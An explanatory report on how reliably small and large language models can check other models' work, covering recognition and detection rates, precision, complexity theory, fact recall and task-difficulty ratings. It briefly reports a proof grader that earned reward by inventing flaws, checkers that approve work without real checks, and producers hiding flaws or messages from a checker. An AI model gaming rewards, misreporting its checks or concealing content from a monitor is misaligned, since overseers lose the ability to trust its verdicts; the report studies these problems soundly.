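# Which tasks a small AI model can check reliably, and which need a stronger one

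## What does it mean for a model to check work, and when can its verdict be trusted?

A language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, having learned from a very large body of writing which fragment is likely to come next. Small models are cheaper to run than large ones, so users have one model write the code, summary or proof and another read the result and decide whether to accept it. How far users can trust a small model to check the work depends on the task.

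*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows much of the difficulty. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13). What is the probability that the sum is even? GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a tidy solution. It listed the primes, separated the one even prime from the five odd ones, and at step three stated that an even sum requires two odd numbers. That leaves out the case where both people pick 2. The remaining steps follow correctly from step three. They count 36 possible pairs, 25 of them with two odd numbers, and give a probability of 25/36. The right answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, then graded the solution step by step. It restated the faulty condition in its own words, confirmed that 5 × 5 is 25, and marked the solution correct.

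GPT-4o is the *producer* here, the model or person that does the task, and Qwen2.5-72B is the *checker*, which judges whether the work is correct. Papers also call the producer a generator, solver or prover, and the checker a verifier or judge. The mistake at step three is a *plausible error*, a coherent and well-presented wrong result that only a checker with the relevant knowledge or reasoning can detect.

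The checker, Qwen2.5-72B, was able to solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues also gave it an answer to the same question from Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller producer, which had listed every case correctly but then added them all up, including the odd sums, to get a probability of 1. Qwen2.5-72B caught the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself, but it did not do the same when checking GPT-4o's smoother text. Errors by strong producers are in general harder to detect. A checker too weak to work out 13/18 could also have failed for that reason. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is not small by ordinary standards. "Small" or "weak" and "strong" are best read as relative terms. The stronger of two models is the one that solves more of the tasks in question, whatever its number of parameters.

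In this report, *depth* means the capability a task demands. This is a working term, not an established measure. Each task has two depths, one for doing it and one for checking it. To do the primes problem, a model has to list the ways a sum can be even. To check GPT-4o's solution, it can repeat that work and compare, or it can look for a pair of primes that contradicts the sentence at step three. Checking demands far less capability than doing for some tasks, and about the same for others.

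### The verdict and the check behind it

A language model can call work correct, and write a page explaining why, without having tested anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) sorts the reasoning behind verdicts into four modes. In verification, the checker does its own work by tracing the code, constructing a counterexample, or solving the problem and comparing answers. In a shortcut, it restates the producer's claims as if that were a test, or gives a verdict of a few words without showing any work. In frame inheritance, it adopts the producer's rule and tests the work against that rule instead of against the problem. In rationalisation, it constructs a plausible argument for the wrong verdict.

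Qwen2.5-72B's approval of GPT-4o's solution looks like frame inheritance. Qwen checked the arithmetic correctly, but under a condition that isn't in the problem.

A checker can also reach a correct verdict without doing the work that would justify it. Elasky and colleagues call a rejection of a wrong answer "lucky" when the checker did none of that work. Training can encourage this. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and noticed that, when it is rewarded for matching experts' scores, it can earn full reward on a flawed proof while inventing the flaws it reports. To fix this, they added a second grading step, called meta-verification, which examines whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the score.

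A longer explanation does not settle whether a checker's verdict can be trusted. A reasoning model is a language model trained further, often by rewarding correct final answers, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The chain often includes passages in which the model appears to recheck its work. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a step decorative if it has almost no influence on the final answer. They test for this by changing some numbers in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In one example, they change the numbers that precede a correct self-check, and the model gives a wrong answer even though the self-check would have been enough to recover the right one. They studied models solving problems themselves, but a checker's explanation is the same kind of text, so the same doubt seems fair.

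Verification is easier to define for agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) defines it as obtaining outside evidence about a finished candidate by running tests, executing the program on a concrete input, or inspecting the file the agent was supposed to produce. A narrow check counts only for the property it tests, and a remark that the result looks correct does not count at all. A checker without tools could not meet this standard, which is stricter than that of Elasky and colleagues, who also accept code traced by hand.

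A model can carry out a real check and still miss the fault. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave models the following report to assess. An app team sends a questionnaire to a million users, receives 3,214 replies, and announces that satisfaction is extremely high, at 4.6 out of 5. Of those who replied, 89% use the app daily, compared with 22% of all users. One model responded by calculating a confidence interval around 4.6. Yin's rubric counts this as an executed check, despite an arithmetic error. But even a correct interval would not address the survey's main flaw, which is that keen users were more likely to reply.

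Yin also wrote requests that nobody could have checked. In one, a user has analysed a dataset, thinks the result is wrong, and asks for help without attaching anything. The model should ask for the data, and should still not offer a diagnosis if the user replies that there is no more information and asks it to continue. Some systems explicitly let the checker withhold judgment. The checker in *Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) compares two pieces of reasoning and can return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient or the two pieces are about different facts. In either case, the system is not allowed to repair the answer.

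A model makes an *honest check* when it bases its verdict on a check it carried out, and abstains if it could not carry one out. "Honest" describes this procedure and implies nothing about the model's motives, and an honest check can still be mistaken.

Rejections are easier to hold to this standard than approvals. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) requires every critique to include a "witness" that a verifier can evaluate for itself, such as a counterexample, a violated constraint or a failing test. The witness against GPT-4o's solution is the pair (2, 2), which anyone can confirm in a second. Approvals can seldom be supported by such short evidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a work on economic theory done with AI agents, points out that when a checker fails to refute a claim, it has shown only that the attempts it made failed. A numerical test run from a single random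 seed may confirm the claim for that seed alone, and a false lemma that both producer and checker accept will pass every round.

### What an approval is worth

Few users can read every explanation, so researchers mostly count verdicts. This requires a benchmark with known answers, which is a fixed set of problems whose solutions the researchers have but the checker doesn't see. They use these solutions to score the producer's answer and then the checker's verdict on it. The *recognition rate* r is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, which papers call the true positive rate. The *detection rate* d is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, or the true negative rate.

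Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct if its final result matches the known one, so a checker that rejects a correct result reached by bad reasoning is marked wrong. Shao and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of scoring by final result, since flawed reasoning can produce the right number and a proof may have no final number to compare.

What a user wants to know is usually neither r nor d. It is how often an approved answer is correct, the *precision*. Let p be the share of the producer's answers that are correct before anyone checks them. Out of all answers, a share p·r is correct and accepted, and a share (1−p)(1−d) is wrong and accepted. So

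$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, write the same formula using the false positive rate, 1−d. They call precision minus p the verifier gain. This report uses the term *verification gain* for how much more often an answer is correct once the checker's rejections are removed.

If 700 of 1,000 answers are correct (p = 0.7), a checker with r = 0.9 accepts 630 of the correct ones. If d = 0.7, it also accepts 90 of the 300 wrong answers, so its precision is 630/720. If d = 0.2, it accepts 240 of the wrong answers, and its precision drops to 630/870. The table compares both cases with a checker that accepts everything.

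| Checker | Correct, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Precision | Verification gain | Plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.9, d = 0.7 | 630 | 90 | 0.875 | 0.175 | 84% |
| r = 0.9, d = 0.2 | 630 | 240 | 0.724 | 0.024 | 69% |
| Accepts everything | 700 | 300 | 0.700 | 0 | 70% |

With d = 0.2, the check added almost nothing. It also did some harm, because it rejected 70 correct answers and only 60 wrong ones.

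The last column shows why plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleading. A program that prints "correct" every time scores 70%, because 70% of the answers are correct. It outscores the checker with d = 0.2, which removes a few errors while the program removes none. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1 instead. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recognition rate, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts and the F1 for "incorrect" ones. The program that accepts everything gets about 0.82 on the first and 0 on the second, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. Zhou and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the mean of r and d, on which this program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

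An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by r/(1−d), where r is the share of correct answers the checker approves and d is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose the odds start at 7 to 3 and r is 0.9. If d is 0.7, the factor is 3 and an approval raises the odds to 7 to 1. If d is only 0.2, the factor is 1.125 and the odds barely change. When r and d add up to 1, the factor is 1 and the verdict carries no information. When they add up to less than 1, approved answers are less likely to be correct than unchecked ones.

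No single score replaces the pair of rates. A checker with r = 0.7 and d = 0.9 has the same balanced accuracy as one with r = 0.9 and d = 0.7. At p = 0.7, the first checker has a precision of 0.94 instead of 0.875, but it rejects 210 of the 700 correct answers instead of 70. That may be acceptable when new answers are easy to generate and accepting a wrong one would do a lot of harm.

Precision also depends on how often the producer is right. If only 20% of the answers to a harder set of tasks are correct, the precision of the checker with r = 0.9 and d = 0.7 drops to 0.43, even on the generous assumption that both rates hold. An answer it approves is then more likely wrong than right. A precision figure from a test set therefore doesn't apply to tasks with a different share of correct answers. Zhou and colleagues show each checker four correct and four wrong answers per problem where they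 can, which is a sensible way to measure r and d but fixes p near one half. Anyone who wants the precision for their own tasks has to put their own p into the formula.

Many systems use the checker as a filter, with the producer trying again until the checker approves an answer. Lu and colleagues note that with unlimited attempts, the share of correct results approaches the checker's precision. This is exact for a single problem, but in a mixed batch the pooled precision can overstate the system's accuracy because it gives more weight to problems where the checker approves more answers. Suppose the producer is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the other half, and the checker approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Pooled precision is 75%. But if the system keeps trying until every problem has an approved answer, 96% of the easy problems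 and 25% of the hard ones end up correct, or about 61% overall. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by computing the share of approved answers that are correct for each problem and then averaging. Where a checker rejects every attempt, they use the producer's unfiltered success rate.

Abstaining can also raise precision. A wrong answer lowers precision only if the checker approves it, so "unknown" works as well as "incorrect" for a wrong answer. If the checker that approved 630 correct answers and 240 wrong ones had abstained on 130 of the correct ones and 160 of the wrong ones, it would have approved 500 correct answers and 80 wrong ones. Its precision would have risen from 0.72 to 0.86 without any improvement in its ability to find errors. The 290 answers left without a verdict would have to go to a stronger model or a person, a step known as *escalation*.

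## Which tasks are easier to check than to do?

Checking a completed Sudoku grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and 3×3 box, plus a comparison with the puzzle's original digits. Filling the grid can take far longer, because the solver has to try digits that turn out not to fit. A model too weak to solve the puzzle may still be able to check a solution, as long as it reads the grid accurately.

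Quanta Magazine's *A Short Guide to Hard Problems* (2018) presents the core questions of computational complexity theory as what is easy for a computer to do and what is almost impossible. The field's standard example is satisfiability. A formula consists of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible settings, about 10^30. Every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas, so each added variable multiplies the work, but checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the clauses.

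NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. For satisfiability, the proof is a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without being given a proof. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check and slow to find, but nobody has proved it.

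Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second, and internet security depends on this difference. Cook suggests that an AI model's unreliability matters less on tasks of this kind, since a user can easily discard its failures. That only helps if the model is sometimes right, because otherwise even a perfect checker will reject every answer.

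Problems in NP are guaranteed to have short proofs only for "yes" answers. If a producer reports that a formula has no satisfying setting, the producer has no setting to show, and the checker can't try all 10^30 settings. Some unsatisfiable formulas have a short refutation (for example, one that requires both "a" and "not-a" fails at once), but most researchers believe that many have none. Whether a formula is unsatisfiable is a question in co-NP, the class of questions whose "no" answers always have short proofs. Similarly, one failing input proves that a program has a bug, but the claim that it has none covers every input.

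### Everyday tasks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares the effort of doing ordinary work with the effort of checking it. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but any layperson can quickly tell whether it works. Answering a question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, may require searching hundreds of websites, but checking a proposed answer is often quick.

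For other tasks, Wei sees little difference between checking and doing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, because the checker has to look at every column to rule out a single wrong digit, and adding the numbers takes little more work than that. Checking can take much less work than doing only when the task takes much more work than reading the question and the result. Wei also includes some data-processing programs among the tasks with little difference, because following another person's code can take as long as writing it.

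Checking can also be harder than doing. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

How hard the website is to check depends on which property is being checked. A layperson can confirm that a photo uploads, but not that the site stores passwords safely. *LLM's Verification Problem* (Yang, 2026) lists web search among the tasks that are easy to check, since a user can click a link to see whether a model invented it. But the click only confirms that the page exists, and someone still has to read the page to find out whether it supports the model's claim. Yang's other examples are code, which a user can compile and run, and mathematical proofs, which a program such as Lean can check if they are in formal notation.

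Preparation can also make a task easier to check. Anyone with an answer key can mark the final answer to a competition problem. A computer can check a program without anyone reading the code if the test cases cover enough situations, as on the programming-exercise site LeetCode. Wei gives naming a Dutch soccer player as an intermediate example. A list of famous players confirms many answers, but a name missing from the list may still be correct.

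In each case, someone did the hard work beforehand. That is worthwhile when many answers to the same question need checking, as in a benchmark or in training. A user with a new question usually has no answer key, because a user who had one wouldn't need to ask. Test cases are more useful here, since a person can often say what a program should return for a few inputs without knowing how to write it. However, passing those tests doesn't show that the program works in situations they don't cover.

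Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to check in the sense that matters for training:

- people agree on what a good solution is;
- checking one takes a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better outputs, which requires an enormous number of verdicts. This is why it matters whether a check is fast, works at scale and can rank answers. Someone checking a single answer mainly needs an agreed standard and a check that accurately reflects it.

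AlphaEvolve, a Google system that Wei describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems that meet all five conditions. One such problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. A program can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure the outer hexagon. This is enough to recognise an improvement, but it can't prove that the arrangement is the smallest possible, because that would require ruling out every smaller one.

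Wei derives what he calls verifier's law from these conditions: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a similar argument, contrasting fast progress in mathematics and code with slower progress in creative and strategic work. If they are right, producers will tend to be weakest on the tasks that users can check least reliably. Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most benchmarks are easy to check. But he notes that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so benchmarks are a poor sample of tasks in general.

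Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on which model attempts it. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* compares 12 models spanning three years on the task of reproducing a piece of research. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that there would have been nothing to grade, so the task would have seemed impossible to verify at the time.

### Is checking easier in general?

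In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people draw too broad a lesson from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. NP therefore supports the claim that checking is easier than doing only for problems where checking is easy.

His counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is easy, since the program can just print a word and end. But checking whether an arbitrary program halts is uncomputable, which means that no single method gives the right answer for every program. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to prove or refute since the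 eighteenth century.

Several readers replied that Wentworth had given the checker an unreasonably broad job. The checker could require a producer who claims that a program halts to prove it, and could reject any program whose proof is too hard to follow. For example, it is easy to see that a program with no loops or recursion halts. A checker that accepts only such programs has a detection rate of 1, because it never accepts one that runs forever, but its recognition rate is low. This is fine for someone who needs any program that halts, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a complicated program already in use.

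One reader offered semiprimes, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes, as a better example. A large one is easy to generate by multiplying two primes. A checker who receives only the product may have to factor it, which Cook calls practically impossible. If the producer also supplies the two primes, the checker only needs to confirm that both are prime and multiply them. How hard the check is therefore depends on what the producer supplies with the answer.

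Checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question need not be harder than answering it, because the checker can ignore the producer's proof, work out the answer itself and compare. This also works for a sum or for the probability in the primes problem, because each has only one correct answer. It doesn't work for a program or an essay, because many different versions can be good. A model may write an excellent program and still be unable to check whether a different one is correct.

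One reader argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that people choose tasks that are easier to check than to do, because those are the easiest to outsource. He added that reviewing seems easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he expects almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. The reader answered that almost nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching each fault is enough to delegate work to AI.

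Work is harder to check when its producer is trying to deceive the checker, because the flaws will be where the checker is least likely to notice them rather than wherever honest mistakes happen to fall. Wentworth's example is secure software, which he considers easier to write than to verify. A reader who disagreed accepted that an attacker can concentrate on one spot while a defender has to cover everything, but argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. In the Underhanded C Contest, entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and this reader found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

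That reply supports using one model to find flaws and another to confirm them, but it doesn't show that the remaining code is safe. Another reader noted that fixing each reported problem and asking for the next never lets anyone trust a claim that nothing is wrong. A third compared checking that a plan has no hidden message to problems in co-NP, since seeing the plan doesn't make it easy to confirm that no message is there. Engineers often get around this by restricting what a producer may submit. For example, many websites let users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the full language of web pages, because it is hard to tell whether HTML is harmless.

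In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth gives his best guess at why he and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree. He thinks Christiano believes solutions are generally easy to check, which would mean people can delegate nearly any kind of work. Much of the disagreement depends on what share of errors a checker must catch. If 60% is enough and the errors are accidental, many everyday tasks are easier to check than to do. Far fewer tasks are easier to check if one missed error would be a disaster, or if the producer is trying to hide it.

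### Nine sets of tasks

Lu and colleagues measured how much checking helps (the "verification gain") on nine sets of problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as producers and checkers. They generated the Sudoku, satisfiability and matrix problems themselves and took the rest from existing benchmarks. The results fall into two groups. In one group, checkers were more accurate relative to the producers' accuracy, and the verification gain was larger.

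| Task set | What it asks for | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Fill 12 blank cells in a 9×9 grid | Larger |
| 3SAT | Satisfy a formula with three entries per clause | Larger |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic word problems | Larger |
| AIME | Solve competition problems for high-school students | Larger |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two 4×4 matrices of whole numbers | Smaller |
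| CSQA | Answer questions about everyday knowledge | Smaller |
| MMLU, social sciences | Answer exam questions in these subjects | Smaller |
| MMLU, STEM | Answer exam questions in science and mathematics | Smaller |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | Smaller |

Lu and colleagues use complexity theory to explain the Sudoku and 3SAT results, since both problems take exponential time to solve but polynomial time to check. Their problems look too small for that to be the main reason. The formulas have at most eight variables, so there are at most 256 possible settings. The sample formula they print has four variables, and one of them, d, appears in all six clauses. Setting d to true satisfies the formula whatever the other values are, so at least half of random guesses are correct. A more likely reason for the gain is that the problem statement includes every rule the checker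 needs, so it can test the answer without recalling any facts about the world.

School mathematics shares some of that advantage, because a checker can often follow the written steps or test the answer against the problem's conditions. However, Lu and colleagues treat AIME, a set that includes contests going back to 1983, as an outlier. They suggest that some models may have seen similar problems in training.

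They argue that checking an answer in specialist science or general knowledge requires essentially the same knowledge as giving it. A model that doesn't know which of two enzymes drives a reaction gains little from seeing one of them named, because it has no calculation to repeat and the question contains no rule that the wrong enzyme would break.

They also found that models check more accurately on the tasks they find easier to solve. Part of that may be because a lenient checker gets high accuracy when most answers are correct. Their result for verification gain is stronger evidence, because gain was higher on easier tasks when a different model did the checking, even though gain can't exceed the share of wrong answers and easier tasks have fewer of them. The relationship disappeared when models checked their own answers.

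### A shortcut for matrix products

Matrix multiplication has a well-known checking shortcut, which the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Lu and colleagues nevertheless put matrix multiplication in the group that gains less and remark that verifying a product offers no shortcut comparable to the one for Sudoku. In Freivalds's method, the checker tests a producer's claim that AB = C without recomputing the product. It picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is correct, the two always agree.

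Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry of C is wrong and should be 50. With r = (1, 1), Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), but Cr is (41, 94), so the checker rejects C. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the checker misses the error. Two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal the error, so a checker that picks r at random detects it half the time.

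A random choice of r detects a wrong product of any size with probability at least one half. Let D be the difference between C and the true product. If C is wrong, some row of D contains a nonzero entry. With every other entry of r fixed, changing the one that multiplies this nonzero entry from 0 to 1 changes the row's total, so at most one of the two choices can make the total zero and hide the error. After k independent tests, the detection rate is at least 1 − 2^(−k), and the recognition rate stays at 1. Ten tests miss a wrong product less than once in a thousand times.

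Multiplying two 1,000×1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications. One test takes a million, plus some additions, so ten tests take a hundredth as many multiplications as the full product. For the 4×4 matrices that Lu and colleagues used, the full product takes 64 multiplications and one test takes 16. Four tests therefore take as many multiplications as the full product, and they guarantee only a 15/16 chance of catching an error. Choosing the entries of r from 0 to 99 instead raises the guarantee to 99% with a single test, but that test takes up to 48 multiplications, some with larger numbers. The remark that there is no shortcut is therefore wrong for matrices in general, though nearly right for the ones in the experiment.

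The random choice matters because a checker that always used (1, 1) would only compare row totals. It would accept a C whose first row was (20, 21) instead of (19, 22), because both rows add up to 41. A producer could exploit such a predictable choice. A language model won't necessarily use the shortcut, either. Lu and colleagues asked their checkers to evaluate the answer step by step, without suggesting any particular test, and a model without a better method will recompute the product.

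### Recognising a fact and recalling it

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes two other gaps between checking and doing from the one that complexity theory explains. The factual gap is between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can't remember a name but would pick it out of a list at once. The aesthetic gap is between appreciating good work and producing it.

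To study this in a controlled setting, they invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They then trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on paraphrases of these facts. During training, they repeatedly asked each model to supply the missing answer, to confirm the correct one and to reject a false one. The models learned to check the facts before they could state them. With more training, most became about as good at stating the facts as at checking them, but Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest, kept a gap throughout. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost much of their ability to state the invented ones but kept more of their ability to check them.

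This seems to conflict with the explanation that Lu and colleagues give. The two are compatible if the gap depends on how often a model has seen a fact. A model can neither state nor check a fact it has never seen, and it can do both with one it has seen many times, so checking helps with facts it has seen a few times. The test format may also matter. CSQA, MMLU and GPQA in their usual form are multiple-choice, so the model answering the question only has to recognize the correct answer among the options, which leaves the checker little advantage.

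Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger commercial models, which they asked about closing stock prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. No model could reliably both state and check the lottery numbers, which few people write about. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was correct 50% of the time. When checking proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If half of the proposed scores are correct, those rates give a precision of 0.87 and a verification gain of 0.37.

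The researchers also consider two people who disagree about a score from that period, one of whom is right. If GPT-5.4 judges both claims, and its verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct one 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, and another source is needed to settle the dispute. That is a useful result for a model that could state only half of these scores itself. But the researchers made the false scores by altering the true ones, and a checker may do worse on plausible wrong answers produced by another model.

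Their results on changed facts show that a model's ability to catch a wrong answer depends on the kind of wrong answer. When they retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models stopped giving the old answer but often still accepted both. A checker with this problem would have a high recognition rate but a poor detection rate on outdated information. Commercial models had a milder form of the problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. They were less likely to reject a false chart position if the song had held it in a neighbouring week than if the song was a random one from the top ten.

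The smaller versions of commercial models had a wider gap and a stronger tendency to agree. Companies often make such models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small models lost more of the large models' ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept correct ones. More reasoning before the answer did not meaningfully improve overall checking. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of the OpenAI models, had learned few of the facts in the two more obscure sets and sensibly declined most requests to state them, but it did not abstain in the same way when asked to check them. When a small model gives a verdict, that is therefore poor evidence that it has the knowledge to support it.

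### Tasks without a clear test

A task can also be hard to check because nobody has said what would count as success. *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, and distinguishes unclear goals from clear goals that are hard to confirm have been met. "Make this report better" has an unclear goal. A stronger checker may guess more accurately what the user wants, but the user can remove the need to guess by saying what they want. "Find every error in this report" has a clear goal, but it is hard to know when no errors are left.

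When the goal is clear, the missing evidence may be expensive to gather or not yet available. Checking the diet would require a long trial. A forecast of next year's sales can't be confirmed today, but in a year a small model can compare it with the actual figure. Until then, even the strongest checker can only judge whether the reasoning is sound. The evidence for an essay's factual claims may already exist, so checking them mostly means looking each one up. A small model with access to the sources might do much of that work, while a strong model without them would have to rely on memory.

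Aesthetic work lacks an agreed standard. Davidson and colleagues note that language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, which suggests that checking is easier than doing here too. But without known correct answers, researchers can't calculate a recognition or detection rate, so they can only count how often a model agrees with people, who also disagree with each other.

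The same limitation affects most measurements of checkers, because a benchmark needs answers that its makers can confirm. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that current evaluations contain too few fuzzy tasks, and that long software projects done by people contain more. A checker's score on mathematics or short coding problems may therefore overstate how well it would judge a long software project.

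## How can the depth of a task be measured before a model is chosen?

Researchers estimate a task's depth by counting how often models solve it, rating the knowledge and reasoning it demands, or timing how long skilled people take to do it. These methods can rank the same two tasks differently. They all measure how hard a task is to do, which may be a poor guide to how hard it is to check.

### Counting how often models succeed

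A task's *pass rate* is the share of attempts that produce a correct answer. If ten models try a problem once each and three solve it, the pass rate is 30%. Calculating it doesn't require a theory of what makes problems hard, but models have to attempt the task first, and someone needs the right answer, or a test that recognises it, to count the successes. Pass rates are therefore useful for sorting the problems in a benchmark, or for a kind of request that comes up every day, but they aren't available for a new request.

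A pass rate also depends on which models took part. If five of the ten were too weak to solve the problem and the researchers leave them out, the same three successes give 60%. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, separates the difficulty of the task from the ability of whoever attempts it. In a common version, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty b with probability

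$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

This is an S-shaped curve, and the number a sets its steepness. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one two units below succeeds 12% of the time. Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only weak models have tried doesn't look harder than it is, because the estimate accounts for their low ability.

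The resulting scale still depends on that table. In a 2026 essay urging others to adopt its method, the ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, objects that such scales shift as new models and benchmarks are added, which happens every few months. Its example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates with item response theory. These shifts matter for tracking progress over years, but someone choosing among today's models loses little if the scale holds only for those models.

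Without an answer key, a user must rely on indirect signs of difficulty. The simplest method is to ask a model how hard the question looks. A developer can also train a predictor on the text of past questions and a record of which ones a model got right, which requires answers to the old questions but not to the new one. A user can also have the model answer several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. But that means running the model before deciding whether to use it, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

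### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a method for rating a task before any model attempts it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* because an average score is a poor guide to individual questions. For example, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, but that figure does not distinguish the easiest problem from the hardest.

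ADeLe has 18 scales of demand. Some papers count 19 dimensions because they include Unguessability, the percentage chance that a guess will be wrong, which is 75 for a question with four options. Of the 18 scales, 11 cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and working out what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, Volume and Atypicality, record how long a task takes and how unfamiliar it is, since either can make a task harder without requiring more ability.

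Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and has a written rubric with three examples per level. The rubrics for academic and professional knowledge follow the stages of schooling. Level 1 is elementary school, level 3 is high school, level 4 is an undergraduate degree, and level 5+ is graduate study or beyond. In the formal sciences, basic arithmetic is level 1 and homological algebra is level 5+. One task can have very different levels on different scales. In a well-known psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

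Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To test the ratings, five people rated a sample and discussed their differences until they reached a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The researchers also tried Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, which averaged 0.74, as reported in the supplement to the version published in *Nature* under the same title (2026). A small model can therefore do much of the rating, though its agreement on formal-science knowledge was only 0.54.

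The researchers then measure a model's ability on each scale by running it on the whole set of questions and calculating its success rate at each level of, say, natural-science knowledge. They keep a level 3 question only if none of its other demands is above 3, so that a failure is less likely to have another cause. They fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B and natural-science knowledge, that level was 4.3, based on 3,785 questions. Because the model fails half the questions at that level, anyone who needs reliable answers should use it on tasks well below it.

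The curve resembles the one from item response theory, but here the rubric fixes the difficulty beforehand. A model's ability can be calculated from its own results alone, and adding other models doesn't change it. Estimates at the top of the scale are less reliable. The set contains few level 5 questions, and the researchers assume that success falls to zero at a hypothetical level 20. They give this assumed point half the total weight in the fit, so an ability estimate above 5 depends heavily on it.

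Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues give an example of how the ratings explain a failure. A model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A single score for "capability" would hide this shortfall, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5.

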